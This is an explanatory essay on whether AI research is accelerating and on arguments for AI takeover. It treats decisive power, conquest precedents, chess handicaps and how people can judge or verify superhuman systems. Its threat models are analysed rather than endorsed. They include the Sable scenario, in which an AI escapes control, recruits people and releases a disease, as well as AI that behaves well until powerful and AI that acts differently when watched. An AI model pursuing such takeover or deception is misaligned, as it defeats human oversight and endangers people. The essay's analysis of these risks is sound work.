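The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 10 depends on an assumed formula and the 12 on a very informal poll. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves, if each line was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. An uplift of more than 2 seems likely, but these methods can't distinguish 4 from 12.

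### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. His argument is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust METR about why the pace increased, which is the most important question.

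METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest had reviewed the person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR says its estimate could be too high if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if the index relies too much on tasks with checkable answers, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if the recent rise in some growth rates continues, if further automation speeds up research again, or if the index understates AI's effects in the real world. Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason, but the evidence the public can check doesn't establish that the pace has doubled.

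### Google DeepMind's two accounts

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also promised to keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control.

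Part of the contradiction comes from different definitions. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, while The Indian Express reserves it for AI that builds a successor with no human involvement. A lab can do plenty of the first without doing any of the second. Even so, a "major factor" in November is hard to reconcile with no significant acceleration in October, unless a lot changed in a few weeks.

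Both accounts also served Google's interests. A finding of strong acceleration in the October report could have meant that Google had crossed one of its own safety thresholds, which FutureSearch notes the company marked as not reached. In late November, Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* how Google had caught up with its rivals. The October report is still better evidence because it comes from a formal safety assessment rather than an interview. It suggests that METR's finding doesn't hold for every frontier lab.

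### Testing AI as a researcher

On many benchmarks over the past year, agents have made progress on AI research where success is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that these tasks are narrow, while much real research is open-ended. It describes a study in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the study dates from July, but the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI takes over the programming and people still decide what is worth doing.

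Better judgement about experiments would also ease the shortage of chips, since a researcher who needs fewer experiments gets more out of the same compute. If labour and compute matter equally, an AI that needed half as many experiments would multiply research output by about 1.4 (√2).

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad set out a detailed case against a runaway process in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He attacks the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. For this to happen, intelligence would have to grow extremely fast for a long time. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not supplied, and he gives several reasons to doubt it:

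- Good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.
- Slow steps hold up the whole process, the same point that Amdahl made about processors.
- Physical limits apply to computing. Transistors can't shrink for ever, and chips need energy and expensive factories.
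- Intelligence may grow far more slowly than what goes into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

The growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and a runaway is still possible if r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. In Bloom's own example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. That puts r at nearly 5.

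Thorstad can answer that denser chips are not the same as more intelligence. This is his last point and the hardest to settle, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. On the usual chess rating scale, for example, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the weaker player, so a steady gain in rating multiplies a player's advantage. The growth model has the same problem. A thousandfold rise in software quality could mean a thousand times as many copies of the same mind, which would be much less useful than a better mind if the copies share their mistakes.

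Physical limits are his weakest objection over the next few years. They will eventually stop growth, but improving AI through software doesn't require smaller transistors, and nothing suggests that the limit is near human ability. His point about slow steps is much stronger, because the need for experiments can make self-improvement slow down instead of speeding up.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is close to assuming that r is at least 1, and Thorstad objects that Chalmers offers too little support for it. When Thorstad wrote, nobody had measured AI speeding up AI research at a frontier lab. METR's study now provides some evidence of this, though a doubled pace for one year is far short of an increase by orders of magnitude.

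Even if Thorstad is right, people might not have much time to respond. In the table's row for an r of 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software still becomes 32 times as good in under four years. If the loop faded after that, it would not be a singularity, but software could still have improved faster than most legislatures can respond.

### A doubled pace is not a runaway

If a company doubles its pace and stays there, ten years of progress takes five years. In a runaway process, the pace keeps rising. If it starts at double the old rate and then doubles every year, the same progress takes about 2.2 years.

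METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over roughly a year, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. thezvi notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included Anthropic's newest internal models. The difference is slight evidence of a continuing rise, but it is well within the margin of error. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

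Cotra's reasoning can support arguments for or against a runaway speed-up. If staff really became twice as productive within a few months while the pace of progress stayed about the same, diminishing returns cancelled most of the gain. But new models take months to train, so the latest productivity gains may not have shown up in the scores yet. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and thezvi says much the same about full recursive self-improvement. Both extrapolations assume that the speed-up compounds, which is the point in dispute.

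A falling doubling time over several generations of models would be much better evidence of a runaway, especially if people and chips were not increasing any faster than before. Outsiders would probably see it late. Anthropic has not released the models behind its recent acceleration. In August, Brinsa reports, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, about three months after the August report. With an r of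 2, the fifth doubling would take half as long as that delay.

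## Whether greater intelligence gives decisive power

However fast AI improves, it gains power only if better thinking lets it control things that people control now, such as money, factories, armies and electricity. Among people, intelligence is an unreliable route to power. Few presidents are the best thinkers in their countries, and being the highest-rated chess player in history doesn't put Magnus Carlsen in a position to take over Norway. People who expect AI to be different answer that two humans differ very little in intelligence compared with a human and a chimpanzee.

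### What a decisive advantage would take

Either an AI or the company or state that controls it could hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that a company or state will gain one the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that no rival can close, and could then develop drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that easily disarm everyone else. They assume that the winner can control its own AI. People who expect AI to cause human extinction mostly agree that AI could provide this much power, but reject the assumption about control.

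A team relying on growth alone would have to grow enormously to gain a decisive lead. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, includes the example of a team with a budget of a billion dollars, which would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, pointed out that even then the team would produce only ten trillion dollars, a modest share of world output (about an eighth at the time). He also thought a government was more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize the government's.

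Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. If an AI company's resource suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, the company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The leading developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so their share would have to grow by a smaller multiple, though still a huge one.

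### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known case that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that because developers train an AI instead of designing it piece by piece, it will end up with goals that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would seek resources that people are using and find a way to take them.

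Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a more intelligent AI would gain decisive power. Someone playing a strong chess program can safely predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. Similarly, Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arrive could not have guessed what a gun does. This makes the argument difficult to test, since its supporters can always attribute the lack of a convincing plan to a failure of human imagination.

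The book gives one plan as an illustration. An AI called Sable copies itself out of its developer's control, gets money online, and pays or tricks people into working for it. Later it releases an engineered disease that causes cancer, and the survivors give AI more computers because they need it to find treatments. At every stage, Sable relies on both its intelligence and people who help it, knowingly or not.

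### How often people argue this way

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers. Of 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 209 concerned existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable. Pessimists drew 106 of these and optimists drew 87.

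Only six chains of reasoning, from four speakers, relied mainly on the intelligence gap. In these, AI soon surpasses people and can then model, predict and exploit them, so people can't control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. In a much more common chain, with 14 examples from 12 speakers, a vastly more capable AI pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Most of these pessimists therefore treat the gap as one premise among several, because their reasoning also requires the AI to have goals that conflict with human survival.

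Three optimists answered that the danger comes from losing control of AI, and that a system can be intelligent without causing this. Ten saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues found that about two thirds of the basic disagreements between the two sides concerned causes or forecasts, while 11% concerned values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. However, the guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, and counting how many speakers hold a view doesn't show whether it is right.

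### Humans and other apes

Oxford University Press, describing Bostrom's book, points out that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains and now decide what happens to gorillas. Humans took a long time to gain this power. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming roughly 12,000 years ago. For most of the time before farming, humans with brains much like ours were scarce and no great threat to gorillas, because they had not yet accumulated our knowledge and tools.

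People without the right accumulated knowledge can be nearly helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate a local fern, nardoo, apparently without the preparation that makes it safe.

Intelligence still mattered, because chimpanzees have had just as long and have accumulated very little. Part of the human advantage seems to be being good at learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantity and causes, but the children were far better at social tasks such as copying a solution.

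An AI wouldn't need 300,000 years to accumulate knowledge, because it learns most of what people have written during training. The comparison with apes therefore understates how quickly AI could become powerful. But people own the tools, and they also build AI, supply its electricity and have the means to switch it off. Gorillas had no such control over humans and could not see the danger coming. The history of apes is good evidence that a more intelligent species can end up in charge, but weak evidence that it can do so quickly while it depends on the less intelligent one.

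### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, looked for cases in which a small force conquered a large one without a huge technical lead. His AI Impacts paper, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, presents three from the early sixteenth century.

| Conqueror | Own soldiers | Target | Local allies | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | about 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | Aztec empire, several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | smallpox |
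| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | some of the Inca generals | a devastating plague, during a civil war |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | crucial to his success | none |

Kokotajlo attributes conquests such as Cortés's to better weapons combined with strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. The skill came largely from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast.

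In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. He noted that many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas', yet Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans were immune to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading three long histories. He points to Afonso, who succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso took only ports, as he intended, while disease was killing the people of both empires that fell to a few hundred men.

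The conquistadors' allies matter more for AI than the epidemics. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror starts small and each victory brings allies for the next battle. He estimates that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Another participant in the discussion added that many of these peoples were enemies of one another and were looking for partners against the strongest local power. The Spanish could also rule with few resources at first, because they left much of the existing system of tribute and local leaders in place.

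The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is evidence that a newcomer with few resources can gain control by joining other people's conflicts. It is not evidence that intelligence brings power, because the Spanish were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. An AI could do the same by advising one faction in a war or an election, without building robots. It would also be immune to human diseases, as the Spanish largely were to smallpox, although an epidemic would kill the people who maintain its machines.

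Conquest is also riskier than it looks from three successes. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions had starved while wandering the Americas. Cortés and Pizarro nearly starved too.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a cleaner test, because players can measure both skill and resources. The Elo system predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings:

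E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

- d is the player's lead in rating points.
- E is the expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half.

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score per game is 0.5 with no rating lead, 0.91 with a lead of 400 points, and 0.99 with a lead of 800. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish at 3700, more than 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. According to the essay, Stockfish still misjudges some positions that any decent player can see are drawn. It beats every human player despite this, so an AI with obvious blind spots could also win a larger conflict.

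These predictions assume that both players start with the same pieces. Leela Chess Zero, another superhuman program, has versions that start without a queen, rook or knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) give results at different speeds. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponents | Result for Leela |
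|---|---|---|---|
| a rook | slow (90 minutes each) | players averaging 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses (71%) |
| a rook | blitz | grandmasters in the world's top 50, averaging 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses (75%) |
| a queen, in return for a knight | blitz | strong titled players | over 86% in the first 300 games |
| a queen, in return for a knight | slightly slower blitz | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz | lost 14–20 |

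Xiong was the only player to win the prize in the queen-for-knight challenge. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, was visibly frustrated when he played Leela, according to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. One contributor explains that a player who starts a queen ahead can survive losing a piece, but after the same loss a player who started only a rook ahead has little advantage left against a far stronger opponent.

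In chess, enough extra material cancels superhuman skill, but it takes more than most people would guess. The amount needed depends heavily on thinking time. If the chess engine Leela with all its pieces is about as strong as Stockfish, playing without a rook lowers its rating by about 800 points in blitz and 1,400 in slow games. These figures are rough because engines earn their ratings against other engines. Leela also moved at blitz speed in the slow games, so only its opponents had the extra time. People with a large advantage in resources are clearly much better at using it when they don't have to hurry.

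The games also suggest how the side with more resources should play. In Jerusalem, Leela won by keeping the board so chaotic that its opponents eventually overlooked something. The players who beat it simplified the position and won the endgame, all with an accuracy of at least 97% as measured by Stockfish. Draws were easier to get. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela would usually draw by repeating moves if it was still far behind. A draw did not win the prize, but it could be enough for people who only want to stop an AI from taking over.

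Leela's skill at playing with missing pieces also comes partly from special training. Stockfish, which has no such training, can lose to a competent amateur if it starts without a queen. The Leela handicap bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers adjusted them as they played. An AI could practise hacking or persuasion many times, but not taking over the world against real governments.

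### How the world differs from chess

In chess both sides see every piece, whereas a real opponent hides information. AI can cope with this too. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. But luck decides many individual hands, so its advantage became clear only over thousands of them.

Chess also has fixed rules, whereas in a conflict with AI, either side could try something the other hadn't considered. The lack of fixed rules would help an inventive AI, but it would also allow people to cut the power, arrest the AI's helpers or destroy a data centre.

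Real conflicts differ from chess mainly in that resources can change sides, as they do in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A captured shogi piece joins the army of the player who captured it, so a small lead can grow quickly. In real conflicts, people can also change sides without a fight. AI has shown some skill at winning allies. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances, and scored more than twice the human average.

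Some people therefore think AI would need only a small advantage. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that AI would only have to make slightly better decisions, more consistently, than any group of people opposing it. If AI had a 55% chance of winning each of many equal contests, it would have about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

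A small advantage in each contest would give AI decisive power only if it could lose nearly half of the contests and keep going. If an early failure alerted people and they shut the system down, AI would have to win every contest. Even with a 95% chance of success at each step, it would complete twenty steps only 36% of the time. A secret plot is more like this case than a takeover through gradual gains in business and politics, where a company can lose a contract and survive.

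Much of the evidence that AI is superhuman comes from mathematics, where there is no opponent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats solving technical problems and acting against opponents who respond as separate abilities. The second requires an AI to anticipate opponents, divide its resources and change plans when something fails. Anyone who claims that AI would overcome human resistance has to explain where this ability would come from.

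Chaotic systems also limit prediction, because small errors in them keep doubling. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days (2 × log₂ 1,000). In a comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, one reader compares world domination to forecasting next year's weather, a task at which somebody much more intelligent than a meteorologist would do hardly any better.

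The objection is sound against an AI that needs to plan everything in advance, but people often succeed without predicting much. A driver can't predict where every car will be in ten minutes but adjusts along the way, as Cortés did after landing in Mexico knowing almost nothing about it. An AI that noticed changes sooner and reacted faster could have a large advantage without predicting any further ahead.

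### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating intelligence as power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people are powerful mainly because of their technology, and that we would already count as superintelligent by our distant ancestors' standards.

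In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that society should concentrate on keeping AI from gaining power, however capable it becomes. Developers and users can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, require human approval for important actions and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

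Intelligence alone doesn't give someone power over others. Brilliant people seldom rule countries, and a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can't order anyone to do anything. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, similarly treats intelligence as useful only in combination with knowledge and control, and points out that control alone can have enormous effects. For example, a foolish person with the authority to launch nuclear weapons is more dangerous than a genius locked in a room.

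The main reply is that people can give AI power themselves. A company that wants the full benefit of an AI has to give it access to accounts, customers and machinery, and competitors who see that this works will do the same. AI can gain power this way without a fight, and every transfer can be sensible for whoever makes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this and argue that poorly controlled AI tends to be bad business. They cite Cruise, a driverless taxi company that lost its California permits after an accident in 2023, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Their argument is good where failures are visible and happen early, but much weaker for an AI that behaves well until it has a lot of power, because its good behaviour persuades people to give it more.

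### Slow experiments

Even an AI with good access may need new technology, and slow experiments would hold it back here as they do in biology. Luuk is arguing against forecasts such as Yudkowsky's from 2008, that self-improvement would reach superintelligence within weeks. Luuk's model calculates how much faster a more intelligent researcher makes discoveries than a less intelligent one, if intelligence only affects which hypothesis to test next:

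M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁) × r) ÷ (b₂ + (1 − b₂) × r)

- b₁ and b₂ are the chances that the more and the less intelligent researcher go straight to the best hypothesis. Otherwise they choose at random.
- r is the share of hypotheses that are productive.
- M is how many times faster the more intelligent researcher makes discoveries.

If b measures how well a researcher chooses hypotheses, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for always choosing the best, an AI with a b of 0.9 has a limited advantage over a human with a b of 0.1. When half of the hypotheses are productive, the AI is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works quite well. When one in ten is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. In simulations, a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a setting with slow physical tests, compared with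 9.4 in a digital setting. Requiring permission for some steps reduced the AI's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8.

The ceiling of 9 depends on Luuk's choice of inputs. Against a researcher who chose almost at random, the simulated AI was up to 82 times as fast. The model also leaves out ways that intelligence improves the tests themselves. A good scientist can design one experiment that settles several questions, or run a hundred experiments at once. Still, if an AI needed to invent a new physical weapon, people would probably have months or years to notice.

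Luuk recognises two ways around the obstacle. The AI may already know what it needs, because somebody has built a dangerous system and protected it badly. Or the decisive step may be purely digital, so that tests take seconds. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, found weaknesses in cryptography without needing a laboratory.

### Extinction is a higher standard

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. They judged all three extremely difficult. People live in many different places, and a disease that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive. They thought existing nuclear arsenals were too small to cause extinction, but could not rule out the other two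 methods.

RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to have that as a goal, gain access to important physical systems, persuade or deceive people to avoid detection, and keep itself running without human maintenance. These requirements are demanding, and the last looks especially remote given current robots.

The study is much less reassuring about domination. The Spanish did not need to kill every Aztec to rule Mexico, and an AI that ruled people could leave some of them alive to run its power stations. People might also voluntarily give AI access to physical systems, because automated factories and electricity grids are profitable. Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's findings and still expect AI to overpower humanity.

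### Rival AIs

LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, expects people's AI assistants to protect them from other AI systems. In Koçak and colleagues' summary of his argument on the podcast, an AI that tries to manipulate somebody will have to get past that person's own assistant, which will be at least as intelligent and will work like a spam filter. He also argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead for long.

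Ordinary countermeasures could also offset a lead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to find every hidden submarine and missile launcher or build a perfect missile defence. They also report the view that spies would soon steal whatever gave one country its lead.

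Rival AIs are probably the best protection against a single AI taking over suddenly, but they do less to keep people in charge. The conquerors in Kokotajlo's examples constantly fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, yet Spain conquered Mexico. The Tlaxcalans, who helped him destroy the Aztec capital, were treated better than their neighbours but also lived under Spanish rule. People who rely on one AI to defeat another could end up in the same position.

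An equally intelligent defender may still lose if attacking is easier than defending. For example, an AI assistant that can block manipulative messages can't filter a virus out of the air.

### When a gap would be decisive

An intelligence gap would give an AI decisive power over people if all of these conditions held:

- The AI, or whoever directs it, wants to dominate.
- It controls enough money, machinery or weapons, or has helpers who do.
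- It can act before people and rival AIs respond.
- It already has the knowledge it needs, or can get it without slow experiments.
- It can keep running if its opponents stop supplying electricity, chips and repairs.
- No comparable AI opposes it effectively.

More intelligence makes several of these conditions easier to meet, but a reckless government could do the same by giving a mediocre AI control of its weapons. For an AI acting alone, the need for electricity, chips and repairs is the clearest obstacle today.

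*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a takeover is easier if AI assists willing humans who are already powerful, and that the danger from such people therefore comes earlier than the danger from AI itself. A president or the head of an AI company could supply the motive, the weapons and the workers. The AI would then only need enough of an advantage to defeat the people who refused to cooperate.

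## Whether people can judge a system that knows more than they do

People can often judge an AI that knows more than they do, because checking an answer can take much less knowledge than finding it. They do worse with advice they can't test quickly, and worse still with a system that behaves differently when it detects signs that someone is watching. The fourth step of the argument, that people cannot judge a system that exceeds them, therefore holds only for some questions.

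The problem is much older than computers. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons and the training to assess them. Hardwig did not conclude that people should stop trusting experts. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) reports his remark that he himself believed many things for which he had no evidence. Scientists also depend on one another in this way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work.

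A second cardiologist can catch the first one's mistakes. If an AI knows more than every human expert, people lose that safeguard and need another. This weakens the view that trusting a superintelligence would take no more blind faith than trusting a cardiologist.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have good grounds for thinking that the expert has them. Goldman (2001) makes this reply to Hardwig in *Experts* and lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

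A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. This sign is even less reliable with language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

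Agreement counts only if the second expert might have noticed the first one's mistake. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that a claim is true:

odds after = odds before × [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

- H means that the claim is true.
- X means that the first expert endorses it, and Y that the second does.
- The first fraction is how many times likelier the first expert is to endorse the claim if it is true than if it is false.
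- The second fraction is the same ratio for the second expert, given that the first has already endorsed the claim.

A guru's blind follower endorses whatever the guru endorses, whether it is true or false, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Copies of one AI model are nearly as dependent on each other, and even different models share many mistakes. Suppose two models each endorse 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If a claim starts at even odds, one endorsement raises the probability that it is true to 90%, and an independent second endorsement raises it to 98.8%. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the first one's mistaken endorsements and 95% of its correct ones, the probability reaches only 93.4%.

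Credentials are a form of agreement too, since a university certifies students who meet its own standards. The nearest equivalents for an AI are benchmark scores and evaluators' reports, which justify less confidence than a diploma. Someone who passes a difficult exam can almost certainly do the easy parts of the job, whereas models that excel on specialists' questions still get some simple ones wrong. Examiners also can't certify an ability they have no way to assess.

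To show how much interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI company's interests are about as easy to see as a drug company's, so anyone can discount its claims about its model's safety. The model's aims are much harder to discover, because it has no financial interests to disclose and nobody can yet read its aims reliably from its parameters.

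Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who know no meteorology can compare an AI's hurricane forecast with the path the storm took.

A clean record can justify using an AI for everyday work, but it is weak evidence against a rare and disastrous failure. If an AI completes n independent tasks without an error, people can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 300 faultless tasks, they can be fairly sure that it fails less than 1% of the time, but they would need three million to be as sure that it fails less than once in a million. An AI waiting for an opportunity to seize power would have a perfect record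 until it acted. The record also starts again, at least partly, each time the developer replaces the model.

Some philosophers doubt that this approach works even for human experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that when experts disagree, laypeople won't reliably reach a better-justified judgement by trying to choose between them. That is plausible for a juror who hears two hired witnesses in one afternoon, but less convincing for AI. People can ask a model thousands of questions whose answers they will learn later, far more than a human expert would have the time or patience to answer.

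### Why checking can be easier than finding

To find the factors of 8,051 by hand, one can divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, until a division leaves no remainder. This takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83. Checking somebody else's answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The difference in effort between factoring a number and checking the answer grows enormously with larger numbers. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in well under a second. Anyone who can do long multiplication could also check it on paper, without trusting the researchers or understanding their method.

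Many useful answers are easy to check. A school can check that a proposed timetable has no clashes, and a programmer can confirm a bug by running the input that triggers it. It is often much harder to check the opposite claim, such as that a program has no bugs. Successful runs can't prove that unless they cover every possible input. The claim that an AI will never deceive its users is hard to check for the same reason.

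Mathematicians use proofs to establish claims about infinitely many cases, but checking a proof used to require people nearly as expert as its author. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The referees found a serious gap in his first version, and he took about a year to repair it.

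A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs mechanically. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, so people who distrust the AI need to trust only the kernel. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again.

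Lean has had bugs too, so the Riemann proof went through several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another.

### Proofs about software

In October 2026 Anthropic applied this method to ordinary software, working with the verification company Theorem and using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work has historically taken experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

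The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. It then proved that the code behind 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library, would not crash under the stated conditions. A separate proof checker, Rocq, verified the results. The work also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

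The proofs come to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). People don't have to read them, but someone does have to read the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, because the checker confirms only that the program meets the specification.

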